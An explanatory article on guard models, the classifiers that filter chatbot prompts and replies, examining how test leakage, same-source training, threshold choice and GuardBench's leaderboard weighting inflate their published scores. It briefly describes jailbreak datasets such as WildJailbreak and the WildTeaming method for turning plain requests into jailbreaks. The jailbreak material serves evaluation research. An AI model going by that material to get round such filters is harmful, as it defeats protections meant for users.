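# Benchmark contamination and overfitting in guard model leaderboards

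## What is a guard model, and what counts as contamination?

A guard model, also called a guardrail model, is a classifier that labels a message to or from a chatbot as safe or unsafe. It is separate from the chatbot it protects. Bassani and Sanchez (2024), who collected 40 test datasets for guard models in *GuardBench*, describe these models as input-output filters that complement the chatbot's own safety training.

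Many guard model scores on public datasets are available, but many developers trained their guards on other parts of those same datasets. A company that runs a chatbot cares about how well a guard will handle its own customers' messages. A higher score on a public test may or may not mean better performance on such unpublished messages, depending on how the guard achieved it.

### What goes in and what comes out

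WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a typical guard model. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes its format. The model receives a user's prompt and, if the chatbot has already answered, the reply. It returns three short answers: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. One prompt in its training data reads "How do I cut through the noise to find the truth?" The correct verdict is "Harmful request: no". The developers deliberately included harmless prompts that contain an alarming word, because crude filters wrongly flag them.

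A safe prompt can get an unsafe reply, so the two need separate verdicts. In an example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's first guard model, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo. A deployer can place a guard before the chatbot to stop harmful prompts, after it to check each reply before the user sees it, or in both places. Rao and colleagues used WildGuard in both places around the chatbot Tulu-2 and inserted a refusal whenever it flagged something. The success rate of 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training) fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of 250 harmless prompts rose from 0.0% to 0.4%.

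Behind the verdict there is usually a number. Llama Guard's first word of output is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to that word serves as a score. Google's guard models answer Yes or No to the question whether a text breaks a given rule, and *ShieldGemma* (2024) turns the two probabilities p into a score between 0 and 1:

score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

A guard model's decision threshold is the score at which its verdict changes from "safe" to "unsafe". Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. Several commercial services don't expose a score, so deployers can't make this adjustment. For the same reason, *Poly-Guard* (2025), a comparison of 19 guards, uses only measures that can be calculated from "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts.

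### Recall, false alarms and the threshold

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 messages, 200 of them harmful, and a guard labels them as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 (true positives, TP) | 40 (false negatives, FN) | 200 |
| Harmless | 80 (false positives, FP) | 720 (true negatives, TN) | 800 |

Four of the standard measures follow from these counts.

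| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful items that the guard flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 160 / 200 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless items that the guard flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 80 / 800 = 0.10 |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 160 / 240 = 0.67 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 320 / 440 = 0.73 |

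F1 is the usual headline figure, but it depends on both prevalence and the threshold. Prevalence is the share of items that are harmful (20% here), and F1 drops when the same guard moves to traffic with a smaller share of harmful messages. Suppose the threshold in the example is raised so that the guard flags 140 harmful messages and 30 harmless ones. Recall falls to 0.70 and FPR to 0.04, while precision rises to 0.82 and F1 to 0.76. The guard would move up a leaderboard even though it is no better than before and now misses 20 more harmful messages.

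AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against FPR at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Computing AUROC requires the individual scores, which the table above doesn't include. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Inan and colleagues report AUPRC, but Bassani and Sanchez chose F1 and recall instead because they found that AUPRC rewards precision at the expense of recall.

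### Contamination: test leakage and same-source training

Researchers disagree about what counts as contamination. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) applies the term to evaluation data that turn up in training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes contamination by a benchmark's training examples from a more severe kind involving its test items. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) counts the use of a benchmark's training set as one form of leakage. The difference matters for guard models because most public safety datasets have a training split for building models and a test split for scoring them. It is clearest to use contamination as the general term for both test leakage and same-source training. Test leakage means that test items, or near copies of them, are in the training data. Same-source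 training means that a developer trained on a dataset's training split and reports a score on its test split, whether or not the training data included any test items.

Test leakage occurs when benchmark items get into a model's training data. Suppose a developer collects every file of harmful prompts she can find in public code repositories. One of them is a copy of a well-known test set, labels included, and 300 of its 2,000 items end up in her training data. If her guard would normally get 80% of the items right and it has memorised those 300, it will score 83%. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which briefly surveys the known ways leakage happens, notes that paraphrased test items get past filters that search for identical strings, and that leakage can also come from datasets derived from a benchmark.

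Same-source training can raise a guard's test score even when no test prompts leak into the training data. For example, a firm might pay twelve people to write and label 10,000 prompts under a five-page rulebook, then shuffle the prompts, publish 8,000 for training and keep 2,000 for testing. A second firm trains a guard on the 8,000 and reports its score on the 2,000. The guard learns that these twelve people write a lot about fireworks, that their harmful requests tend to open with "Tell me how to", and that the rulebook treats swearing as unsafe. All of this raises its test score, but little of it will help the guard at a bank's help desk.

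Training a guard model on a benchmark's training split is not cheating, because the split exists for that purpose. The rule in machine learning is "Anything goes on the training set," according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a 2025 book by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. If a deployer's traffic resembled the dataset, training on that split would be sensible.

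The score misleads when someone reads it as a forecast, or compares two guards when only one has trained on similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how large the distortion can be in general language models. They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of training computation, the newer ones led by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning. When the researchers gave every model the same additional training on tasks of that kind, both leads shrank to about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Memorised answers were probably not the cause. Familiarity with the test's format was enough to produce a lead on two other benchmarks, where the newer models had none until the researchers rewrote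 the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

Those were not guard models, and their practice material was less similar to the test than a dataset's own training split would be; for MMLU it came from other multiple-choice benchmarks. The first Llama Guard results look similar, though. Inan and colleagues labelled 13,997 prompts and replies and split them at random, 3:1, into training and test sets. On the test prompts, Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service, a lead of 18 points. On OpenAI's own test set, which has the same characteristics as that service's training data, OpenAI was narrowly ahead, 0.856 to 0.847. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that neither had trained on, Llama Guard led by 4 points, 0.626 to 0.588.

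Part of the home advantage came from definitions. Llama Guard's test set labels requests about illegal weapons and drugs as harmful, but OpenAI's service had no categories for them. A dataset's training and test splits share labelling rules like these, and the rules can be arbitrary. Annotators for Aegis, a safety dataset from Nvidia, could mark a borderline item "Needs Caution", and Nvidia released two guards, one that treats those items as harmful and one that treats them as harmless. A guard trained under one convention loses points on a test that follows the other, even if it recognises the content equally well.

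Style and topic mix matter too, and sometimes a small amount of data has a large effect. When Rao and colleagues left real users' prompts out of WildGuard's training data (1,888 items, about 2% of the total), F1 on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points. F1 for harmful prompts on WildGuard's own test set fell by 0.2 points.

### Common ancestors and repeated selection

A benchmark can also share prompts with a guard's training data even when the two datasets have different names, authors and licences. Suppose a university lab relabels 5,000 prompts from an old public collection, and a start-up takes prompts from the same collection, adds chatbot replies and publishes the result as a benchmark. A guard trained on the lab's data and scored on the start-up's benchmark appears to have passed an independent test, but it may have been trained on many of the same prompts.

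Many safety datasets trace back to prompts that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022: HH-RLHF, a set of human preference data, and a companion set of attempts to provoke harmful replies. According to Rao and colleagues, the Aegis training and test sets took their prompts from HH-RLHF, and BeaverTails, a large set of labelled question-answer pairs, partly did too. SafeRLHF shares its prompts with BeaverTails. Llama Guard's training prompts also came from Anthropic, and *ShieldGemma* reports 14,000 HH-RLHF items in the pool from which Google drew its training and test examples. WildGuard's training data includes 9,491 prompts from Anthropic, and its published scores include results on Aegis, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. A common source does not prove that any one prompt appears in both the training and test data, but it is a good reason to check before calling a test external.

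Even a test with no link to the training data becomes less reliable if people keep using its scores to choose models. For example, suppose a team has 20 versions of a guard, each with a long-run accuracy of 85%. On a public test of 400 items, chance alone gives each version's score a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400), or 1.8 points. If the scores are independent, the best of the 20 is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The team therefore publishes a version that scores about 88%, three points above its true accuracy. Real versions of one guard make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller in practice, but not zero.

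A held-out test gives a fair estimate of performance only if the model is independent of it. As *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains, that independence ends once a team changes its model in response to a test score. The public score can then keep rising while true performance stays the same. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two chatbots' answers, provides an extreme case. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private variants that Meta had tested there before releasing Llama 4, and showed that picking the best of many variants inflates the published score. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 also chose their data mixtures through extensive trials on benchmarks.

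The threshold is the easiest part of a guard model to tune. *GuardNet* (2026) ranks detectors by the highest F1 that each reaches at any threshold on the 200 test items. Choosing a threshold this way requires the correct answers, so a deployer can't do it on unlabelled traffic. *ShieldGemma* reports best-threshold F1 for models that output scores but plain F1 for models that output only a verdict, such as WildGuard, so the comparison favours Google's own guards. Inan and colleagues picked the most favourable threshold for a rival, Microsoft's Azure service, so the practice is not always self-serving.

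Guard model research still relies on a few old tests. For example, *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) scores its new guard on BeaverTails, Aegis, WildGuard's test set and OpenAI's moderation set, all from 2023 or 2024. The best large study of test reuse, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. It compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions on the Kaggle platform, where contestants had repeatedly submitted to the same public test. That result may not carry over to guards, for two reasons. Kaggle hides the test labels, whereas anyone can download a public safety dataset with its labels. Kaggle also usually draws its final test at random from the same pool as the public one, so a stable ranking there doesn't show whether rankings would hold on messages from a different source.

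## Which guard models are trained on the datasets that score them?

Most developers who disclose their guard's training data also publish scores on tests from the same datasets. Rao and colleagues surveyed eleven moderation tools in 2024 and found public training data for only three: their own WildGuard, Nvidia's Aegis guards, and BeaverDam, a guard from the BeaverTails team. Each of the three has a published score on the test split of the dataset it was trained on.

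Newer guards are often trained on several public datasets at once. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They trained it on the training splits of Aegis, BeaverTails, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix (the dataset behind WildGuard), and tested it on all four datasets. In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, adding explanations written by larger models. BeaverTails was also one of their four tests.

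Roblox Guard 1.0, from the game platform Roblox, has the largest disclosed training mixture. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) report 384,233 training examples in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. BeaverTails supplied 99,481 of them, WildGuardMix 86,717 and Aegis 24,204, so 55% came from public safety datasets. The team generated the other 173,831 with language models. The model's published results include tests from all three public datasets.

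Roblox kept each dataset's own labels and category definitions instead of converting them to one scheme. The guard receives a list of categories along with the message in both training and testing. This should help it follow whatever rules a deployer writes. It also trains the guard to apply Aegis's rules the way Aegis's annotators did, which is useful mainly on the Aegis test.

### Leaked and undisclosed data

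One Nvidia guard has a more serious problem than same-source training. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, report that the training data for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 derive partly from Aegis 2.0, the second version of Nvidia's dataset, and overlap with its held-out splits. The guard had the highest F1 on Aegis 2.0 prompts, 0.87, of the fifteen guards in their main comparison. They flagged this score for test leakage but did not recalculate it without the overlapping items. They also built a competing guard, and its training data overlapped with 21% of the same test prompts.

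Other developers disclose too little for outsiders to check. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes more than 1.19 million human-labelled and synthetic training examples without naming their public sources, if there are any. The team had language models write new prompts from "seed prompts", whose origin the report doesn't state either. MD-Judge, a classifier of chatbot replies, has a private training set, according to both Liu and colleagues and *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025), which presents a related guard for text and images. That set could still contain public training splits.

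Meta had not released the training data for Llama Guard or Llama Guard 2 at the time of Rao and colleagues' survey. Wen and colleagues mention that Llama Guard 2 used BeaverTails, but they don't say whether it was for training or testing. ThinkGuard starts from Llama Guard 3, so its training data also includes whatever Llama Guard 3 was trained on. IBM discloses somewhat more about Granite Guardian, whose model card describes training data made up of chatbot replies to HH-RLHF prompts, labelled by hired annotators, and synthetic data.

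The table below marks undisclosed training data as unknown, which does not mean the data is free of benchmark datasets. A guard with undisclosed data may have the same advantage as one that publishes its list of training datasets, but the table can show the overlap only for the guard that publishes its list.

Many of these guards have scores on the same nine tests ("the nine" in the table): ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation set, Aegis, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench, WildGuardTest, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and XSTest. Some of the scores come from rival developers' comparisons.

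| Guard | Year | Known training data | Public tests with published scores | Training and test split from the same dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard series | From 2023 | First version: Anthropic prompts with Meta's labels. Later versions: unknown | The nine | First version: only on Meta's own test. Later versions: unknown |
| BeaverDam | 2023 | BeaverTails | BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, HarmBench, XSTest, WildGuardTest | Yes: BeaverTails |
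| MD-Judge | 2024 | Private | BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, HarmBench, XSTest, WildGuardTest | Unknown |
| WildGuard | 2024 | WildGuardMix, which includes prompts from Aegis's training split | The nine | Yes: WildGuardMix and Aegis |
| Granite Guardian | 2024 | HH-RLHF prompts with new replies and labels; synthetic data | Several of the nine, including Aegis, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF | None disclosed |
| ThinkGuard | 2025 | BeaverTails, on top of Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails, ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation set, WildGuardMix | Yes: BeaverTails |
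| GuardReasoner | 2025 | WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, Aegis, ToxicChat | The nine | Yes: all four |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | Over 1.19 million examples, public sources unknown | The nine, Aegis 2.0 and multilingual sets | Unknown |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 2025 | BeaverTails, WildGuardMix, Aegis; synthetic data | The nine and Aegis 2.0 | Yes: all three |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 | 2025 | Partly derived from Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and others | Yes: Aegis 2.0, with test leakage |

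WildGuard's training data include the Anthropic prompts that make up Aegis's training split. This overlap is easy to overlook because Rao and colleagues list Aegis among the existing public benchmarks. It may partly explain why WildGuard beat both of Nvidia's own guards on the Aegis test, with an F1 of 89.4 against 84.8 for the better Nvidia guard.

### When one developer makes both the guard and the test

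Developers often release a guard model and a dataset together. Other researchers then adopt the dataset as a public benchmark, which scores the guard by its own developer's definition of harm.

Rao and colleagues compared twelve tools on chatbot replies from four public tests. On each test, the highest score went to a guard from a team that had made all or part of that test.

| Test of replies | Highest-scoring guard | F1 on this test | Lead over the next developer's tool | Same guard's F1 on WildGuardTest replies |
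|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | HarmBench-Mistral | 87.0 | 0.7 | 60.1 |
| SafeRLHF | BeaverDam | 72.1 | 4.2 | 63.4 |
| BeaverTails | BeaverDam | 89.9 | 3.2 | 63.4 |
| XSTest, with replies added | WildGuard | 94.7 | 3.4 | 75.4 |

BeaverTails and SafeRLHF both come from PKU-Alignment, which also made BeaverDam. XSTest originally contained only prompts. Rao's team added replies and had them labelled in much the same way as WildGuardTest.

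A guard model does not always rank first on its own developer's test. On the replies in WildGuardTest, GPT-4 (77.3) and MD-Judge (76.8) both beat WildGuard (75.4). A guard can also rank first on its developer's test because the developer cares most about that kind of harm and has worked hardest on it. Still, someone who read only the BeaverTails column would think BeaverDam was the best available classifier of replies, even though it trails WildGuard by 12 points on WildGuardTest.

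Nvidia's guards show a similar pattern in a comparison by a competitor, the Qwen team, which scored several guards on fourteen English tests. NemoGuard-8B, which Nvidia trained on Aegis 2.0, came first only on Aegis 2.0 prompts and replies, by small margins of 0.5 and 1.1 points.

The biggest gap appears on the Qwen team's private test of politically sensitive material in Chinese. The largest Qwen3Guard model reached an F1 of 88.6 on the prompts, compared with 48.3 for the best rival, PolyGuard, a multilingual guard unrelated to the Poly-Guard comparison mentioned earlier. Qwen's safety policy has a category for politically sensitive topics, and a guard whose policy lacks one is unlikely to flag such prompts. The test therefore measures agreement with Qwen's policy as much as skill. Including it also raises the headline figure, Qwen3Guard's average lead over PolyGuard on Chinese prompts,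 from 4.9 points over two tests to 16.7 over three.

Sometimes the only visible link between a guard and a test is that their papers share authors. S-Eval is a large collection of harmful prompts in English and Chinese, many of them disguised with one of ten attack strategies. Its paper shares five authors with the paper on the guard YuFeng-XGuard. When Oblakov and colleagues measured recall on S-Eval's attack prompts, both sizes of YuFeng-XGuard reached 0.95. The team's own guard, which had some S-Eval wording in its training data, reached 0.80, and the other twelve guards ranged from 0.42 to 0.68.

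It is unknown whether YuFeng-XGuard's developers trained it on S-Eval, and a later test gives a less striking result. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took its harmful prompts from S-Eval and added harmless ones from another source. The larger YuFeng-XGuard ranked fourth of 18 guards at classifying those prompts, but first at classifying the replies. Recall on a set with no harmless items doesn't measure false alarms, which may explain some of the difference.

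### Shared ancestry

Four sources recur in the training and test sets discussed here.

- Anthropic's prompts from 2022. The previous section traced Aegis, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and the training data of Llama Guard and WildGuard to these. Nandwana and colleagues trace Aegis 2.0 to HH-RLHF as well. GuardReasoner and Roblox Guard inherit the prompts through Aegis and BeaverTails, and Oblakov and colleagues took Anthropic's red-team prompts directly.
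- Public chatbot demos run by LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena. ToxicChat consists of messages that people typed into these demos. LMSYS also published LMSYS-Chat-1M, a much larger set of real conversations, and WildGuardMix includes prompts from it.
- WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. WildGuardMix includes some of its prompts, and the harmless prompts in TRACE come from it.
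- WildTeaming, a method for turning plain requests into jailbreaks. It collects tactics from real conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and has a language model apply several of them to a new request. The researchers who developed it used it to make the dataset WildJailbreak, and Rao and colleagues used it to make the jailbreaks in WildGuardMix.

The last of these affects how to interpret WildGuard's strong result in the trial with Tulu-2, described earlier. The jailbreak prompts came from WildJailbreak, so the same method had produced both the attacks and the guard's training examples. WildGuard let through 2.4% of the prompts, while the four other guards, which had not been trained on examples made that way, let through between 12.4% and 53.1%.

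A newer detector has the same advantage. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) used WildGuardMix to train a small classifier that reads a chatbot's internal activations instead of the text. They emphasise its F1 of 98.4 on WildJailbreak, against 96.9 for the best guard model, as evidence of robustness to jailbreaks. The score is good evidence about jailbreaks made with WildTeaming, but it doesn't show how the detector would handle attacks built in other ways.

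These dataset families also include translations. The Qwen team tests its guard on Chinese versions of ToxicChat, WildGuardTest, XSTest and BeaverTails, and Oblakov and colleagues trained theirs partly on a Russian version of WildGuardMix. Searching for matching words cannot reveal that a Chinese test prompt is a translation of an English training prompt.

### Deduplication and separate reporting

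Oblakov and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they tried to keep test items out of their training data. They deleted exact duplicates within it, screened for near-duplicates, and then compared candidate examples with four held-out test sets. Their first rule was useless because it looked for shared four-character sequences, which turn up in almost any text, and so it removed 92–96% of the candidates.

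A stricter test for near matches also failed, this time because it removed too many harmless prompts, which the training data deliberately pair with harmful ones on the same topic. At the stage that contributed most of the final data, the team deleted only exact copies of whole messages at least 40 characters long and set near matches aside for review. Aegis 2.0 was the only outside benchmark among the four sets. A later audit still found overlap with four of the tests in the results.

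Nandwana and colleagues describe no comparable check for Roblox Guard. They list ToxicChat, SafeRLHF, XSTest and HarmBench as "out-of-domain" tests, but that label is doubtful for SafeRLHF, which shares prompts with BeaverTails, the largest public source in Roblox's training data. To reduce overfitting, the Qwen team split its training data in half and used models trained on one half to correct labels in the other. This improves the labels but doesn't remove any overlap between the training data and public tests.

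Most of the papers combine tests from datasets the model was trained on with tests from other sources in one average. Wen and colleagues average BeaverTails with three tests from other sources. Mohammad and Bayazıt include WildGuardMix in an average of eight. Rao and colleagues do better in one respect, because they report WildGuardTest separately from the public benchmarks, but they keep Aegis in the public group.

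Liu and colleagues weight each test by its number of items when calculating GuardReasoner's headline figures. As a result, tests from the guard's own training sources make up 71% of the weight for prompts, 61% for replies and 78% for detecting refusals.

Grouping the published scores by whether each test comes from GuardReasoner's training sources changes one of the rankings. On prompts, the largest GuardReasoner model beats WildGuard by 81.1 to 78.0 overall, but on the three tests from outside those sources, the same weighting puts WildGuard slightly ahead, 76.6 to 75.7. On replies, GuardReasoner still leads on the tests from outside its sources, but only because of SafeRLHF, which shares prompts with BeaverTails. WildGuard is narrowly ahead on the other two.

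### Why developers train on public data anyway

Labelled examples are expensive. For WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues paid for three independent judgments on each of 1,725 prompt-reply pairs and discarded items on which no two annotators agreed. Roblox had three policy experts label each of the 2,872 items in its own test set, RobloxGuard-Eval. Most teams could not afford to do the same for a training set of several hundred thousand examples. Labelled examples are even scarcer in languages other than English. The Qwen team says it machine-translated its training data into 15 more languages because multilingual safety datasets are scarce.

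Public training data are also useful for research. Nandwana and colleagues argue that open sources make their work easier to reproduce. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) compares guards that reason before answering with guards that don't, and trains both kinds on WildGuardMix. Because both use the same data, better training examples can't explain a difference in their scores.

Developers also hope that varied data will improve a guard on every kind of message, including kinds that no benchmark covers. Liu and colleagues found some support for this when they trained GuardReasoner on subsets of its data. One subset has exactly as many examples as the full data without BeaverTails. Going from that subset to the full data raised average F1 on the prompt tests by 2.3 to 2.5 points at all three model sizes. None of those tests comes from BeaverTails, so familiarity with the test can explain little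 of the gain. The small Aegis test is a partial exception, because it shares Anthropic's prompts with BeaverTails.

WildGuard's results suggest the same, with a complication. Rao and colleagues retrained it without the prompts from older, human-written safety datasets, most of them Anthropic's. F1 on WildGuardTest's prompts, which language models had generated from scratch, fell from 88.9 to 86.8, so the older prompts did help on material of a different origin. But average F1 on the four public reply tests fell much more, from 82.4 to 76.4, and two of those tests, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, derive in part from Anthropic prompts. The benefit was probably a mix of general improvement and familiarity with the test material, which an average cannot separate.

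More public data can also make a guard worse. Before adding written reasoning, Liu and colleagues trained plain classifiers on WildGuardMix alone and on all four of their datasets. They describe the results as comparable, which is fair for the two smaller models. But the largest model's average F1 fell from 78.9 with WildGuardMix alone to 67.5 with all four datasets. Most of the loss was in detecting refusals, where F1 fell from 87.7 to 56.6, while scores on replies rose by 5 points.

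Public datasets also don't cover everything. A version of Roblox Guard trained without the synthetic examples scored 49.2 on OpenAI's moderation set, compared with 70.3 for the full version, and did far worse on Roblox's own categories.

A developer can use the broadest possible training data and still report results honestly by excluding test splits of the same datasets. Oblakov and colleagues trained their guard on WildGuardMix, said that the dataset's held-out split was therefore not an independent test, and omitted that split from their results tables.

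## What does GuardBench reward?

GuardBench's online leaderboard ranks guard models by a single average score. A guard gets a high average mainly by flagging readily and by handling prompts machine-translated from English. Harmful messages from real chatbot users have very little effect on the average. Bassani and Sanchez published the benchmark at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2024. The leaderboard followed in 2025 and scores guards differently from the original paper.

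### What the 40 datasets contain

Bassani and Sanchez considered more than 100 datasets about chatbot safety and kept 35. A dataset had to be public, in English, under a permissive licence and easy to convert to safe/unsafe labels. They rejected social media posts, because people write differently to a chatbot, and datasets labelled by an automated tool. They also left out jailbreaks, but kept any plain harmful requests from jailbreak datasets.

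They then made five datasets of their own. Four are machine translations of the same English prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. Native speakers rated about 100 translations per language, and the average was above four out of five. For the fifth, UnsafeQA, the researchers had an uncensored chatbot reply to harmful requests, instructing it to answer harmlessly in half the cases and harmfully in the other half. They labelled each reply according to its instruction and checked a sample by hand.

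| Type of item | Datasets | Items | Largest datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 28 | 30,221 | ToxicChat (5,083), DynaHate (4,120), HateCheck (3,728), AART (3,269) |
| Translated prompts | 4 | 123,408 | 30,852 in each language |
| Single replies | 2 | 33,268 | UnsafeQA (22,180), BeaverTails (11,088) |
| Longer conversations | 6 | 46,279 | ProsocialDialog (25,029), HarmfulQA (16,459) |

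Machine translations make up 53% of GuardBench's items. The English prompt datasets range in size from 40 to 5,083 items, and four hate speech datasets supply almost a third of the English prompts. Those four contain mostly statements about groups of people rather than requests to a chatbot.

Few of the prompts come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Language models wrote ten of the 28 English prompt datasets, and three more come from templates. In most of the human-written datasets, people wrote the prompts as test cases. ToxicChat is the clear exception, with messages from real chatbot users, and it supplies about one in six English prompts. But only 7% of its messages are unsafe, so it contributes about 360 of the benchmark's harmful English prompts, or 2%.

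### Safe or unsafe

The source datasets have different lists of harms, and some have no list, so Bassani and Sanchez reduced every label to safe or unsafe. They judged that the datasets broadly agree on that distinction, but borderline cases are inconsistent. A prompt in OpenAI's moderation set counts as unsafe if it falls under one of eight headings, such as hate, violence or self-harm. Drugs are not among them, so a request for a drug recipe would count as safe, but a reply containing the recipe would count as unsafe in BeaverTails, which has a heading for drugs.

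Some datasets have graded labels, which require a cut-off between safe and unsafe. ProsocialDialog rates conversations on five levels, from "casual" to "needs intervention". GuardBench counts only the top two levels as unsafe, so conversations rated "probably needs caution" are labelled safe. A guard with a stricter policy loses points for flagging those conversations, even if it applies its own policy correctly.

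The paper reports F1 for the 21 datasets that contain both safe and unsafe items. The other 19, all English prompts, contain only unsafe items. Every flag on them is correct, so precision is meaningless and the paper reports recall instead. A guard that flagged every message would score 100% on all 19. Bassani and Sanchez warn that these datasets can reveal a guard's weakness at recognising harm, but that good results on them don't establish general strength or justify broad claims about quality.

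GuardBench scores each guard separately on every dataset and reports no overall average. It names no best guard for prompts because MD-Judge and the stricter of Nvidia's two Aegis guards score so closely. For conversations, it ranks MD-Judge first, although an ordinary Mistral chatbot often did about as well when given MD-Judge's safety policy.

The paper also marks some scores with an asterisk to show that the model was trained on data from the same source as the test set. MD-Judge's scores on ToxicChat and BeaverTails both have one. Liu and colleagues describe MD-Judge's training set as private, but Bassani and Sanchez name BeaverTails, ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M as sources for it. Their asterisks are incomplete, since two older classifiers trained on ToxiGen, one of the hate speech datasets, have unmarked scores on it.

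### Six columns, five of them the same prompts

The online GuardBench leaderboard lists 15 guards and shows six F1 scores for each, without asterisks. One column covers English prompts, four cover the translations, and one covers English replies. The overall score is the plain average of the six. For the top-ranked guard, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, the calculation is:

(90.09 + 86.22 + 85.41 + 85.35 + 84.84 + 86.36) / 6 = 86.38

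The prompt columns pool the English datasets that Bassani and Sanchez translated (25 of the 28). Pooling technically solves the problem with unsafe-only datasets, since every column now includes harmless prompts. But unsafe-only datasets still supply at least half of the harmful prompts, and the harmless ones come from other datasets, so a guard can gain points by recognising a dataset's style.

The leaderboard lists "33k+" items in its reply column, which seems to combine BeaverTails and UnsafeQA, since together they have 33,268. The scores are consistent with this. For all five guards that appear in both the paper and the leaderboard, the reply score falls between the paper's scores on those two datasets. If so, two-thirds of the column consists of replies from the one uncensored chatbot. The six datasets of longer conversations don't appear to count at all.

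Each English prompt therefore affects the average five times, once in English and four times in translation. Translations account for two-thirds of a guard's score, and replies for only a sixth. The four translated columns are also largely redundant, since every guard except MD-Judge has scores within four points of each other across them.

The table shows ten of the 15 guards, with the translated columns averaged.

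| Rank | Guard | English prompts | English replies | Translated prompts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 90.1 | 86.2 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| 2 | Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 90.4 | 84.3 | 84.6 | 85.5 |
| 5 | Nvidia Aegis, stricter version | 85.0 | 78.7 | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| 7 | Nvidia Aegis, more permissive version | 84.1 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| 9 | Llama Guard 3 8B | 82.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 78.3 |
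| 11 | MD-Judge | 86.1 | 85.9 | 68.5 | 74.3 |
| 12 | Llama Guard | 81.6 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 72.7 |
| 13 | ShieldGemma 2B | 77.2 | 64.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| 14 | ShieldGemma 9B | 77.4 | 61.3 | 71.6 | 70.9 |
| 15 | Llama Guard 3 1B | 78.0 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 70.8 |

This weighting can lower a model's rank by several places. MD-Judge, for example, ranks second on English replies, a third of a point behind the leader, and sixth on English prompts. It would rank fifth if only those two columns were averaged. But it loses almost 18 points on the translations and falls to eleventh overall, behind Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 8B, even though it beats both by several points on English prompts and English replies.

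That drop matters to a company whose customers write in Italian but is irrelevant to one whose customers write in English. The overall ranking would lead the second company away from one of the better guards on the list. MD-Judge's English scores should themselves be adjusted downward because it was trained on BeaverTails and ToxicChat, but the average doesn't account for that either.

### A guard that flags everything

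A guard that labelled every message unsafe would be useless, because it would block the whole service. It is still a good way to test a scoring system. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the prevalence p, so:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

According to Bassani and Sanchez, 61% of the translated prompts are unsafe. The English column contains the same prompts, so the share should be the same there. This gives an F1 of 1.22 / 1.61, or about 0.76, in each of the five prompt columns. For the replies, combining BeaverTails (55% unsafe) and UnsafeQA (50%) gives a prevalence of about 52% and an F1 of 0.68. On the leaderboard's scale the average is:

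(5 × 75.8 + 68.1) / 6 = 74.5

That is level with MD-Judge, at 74.3, and above four of the listed guards: the original Llama Guard, both ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 3 1B. Because the published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, the exact figure could be between 74.1 and 74.9, a range that includes MD-Judge's score and is above the scores of the other four guards.

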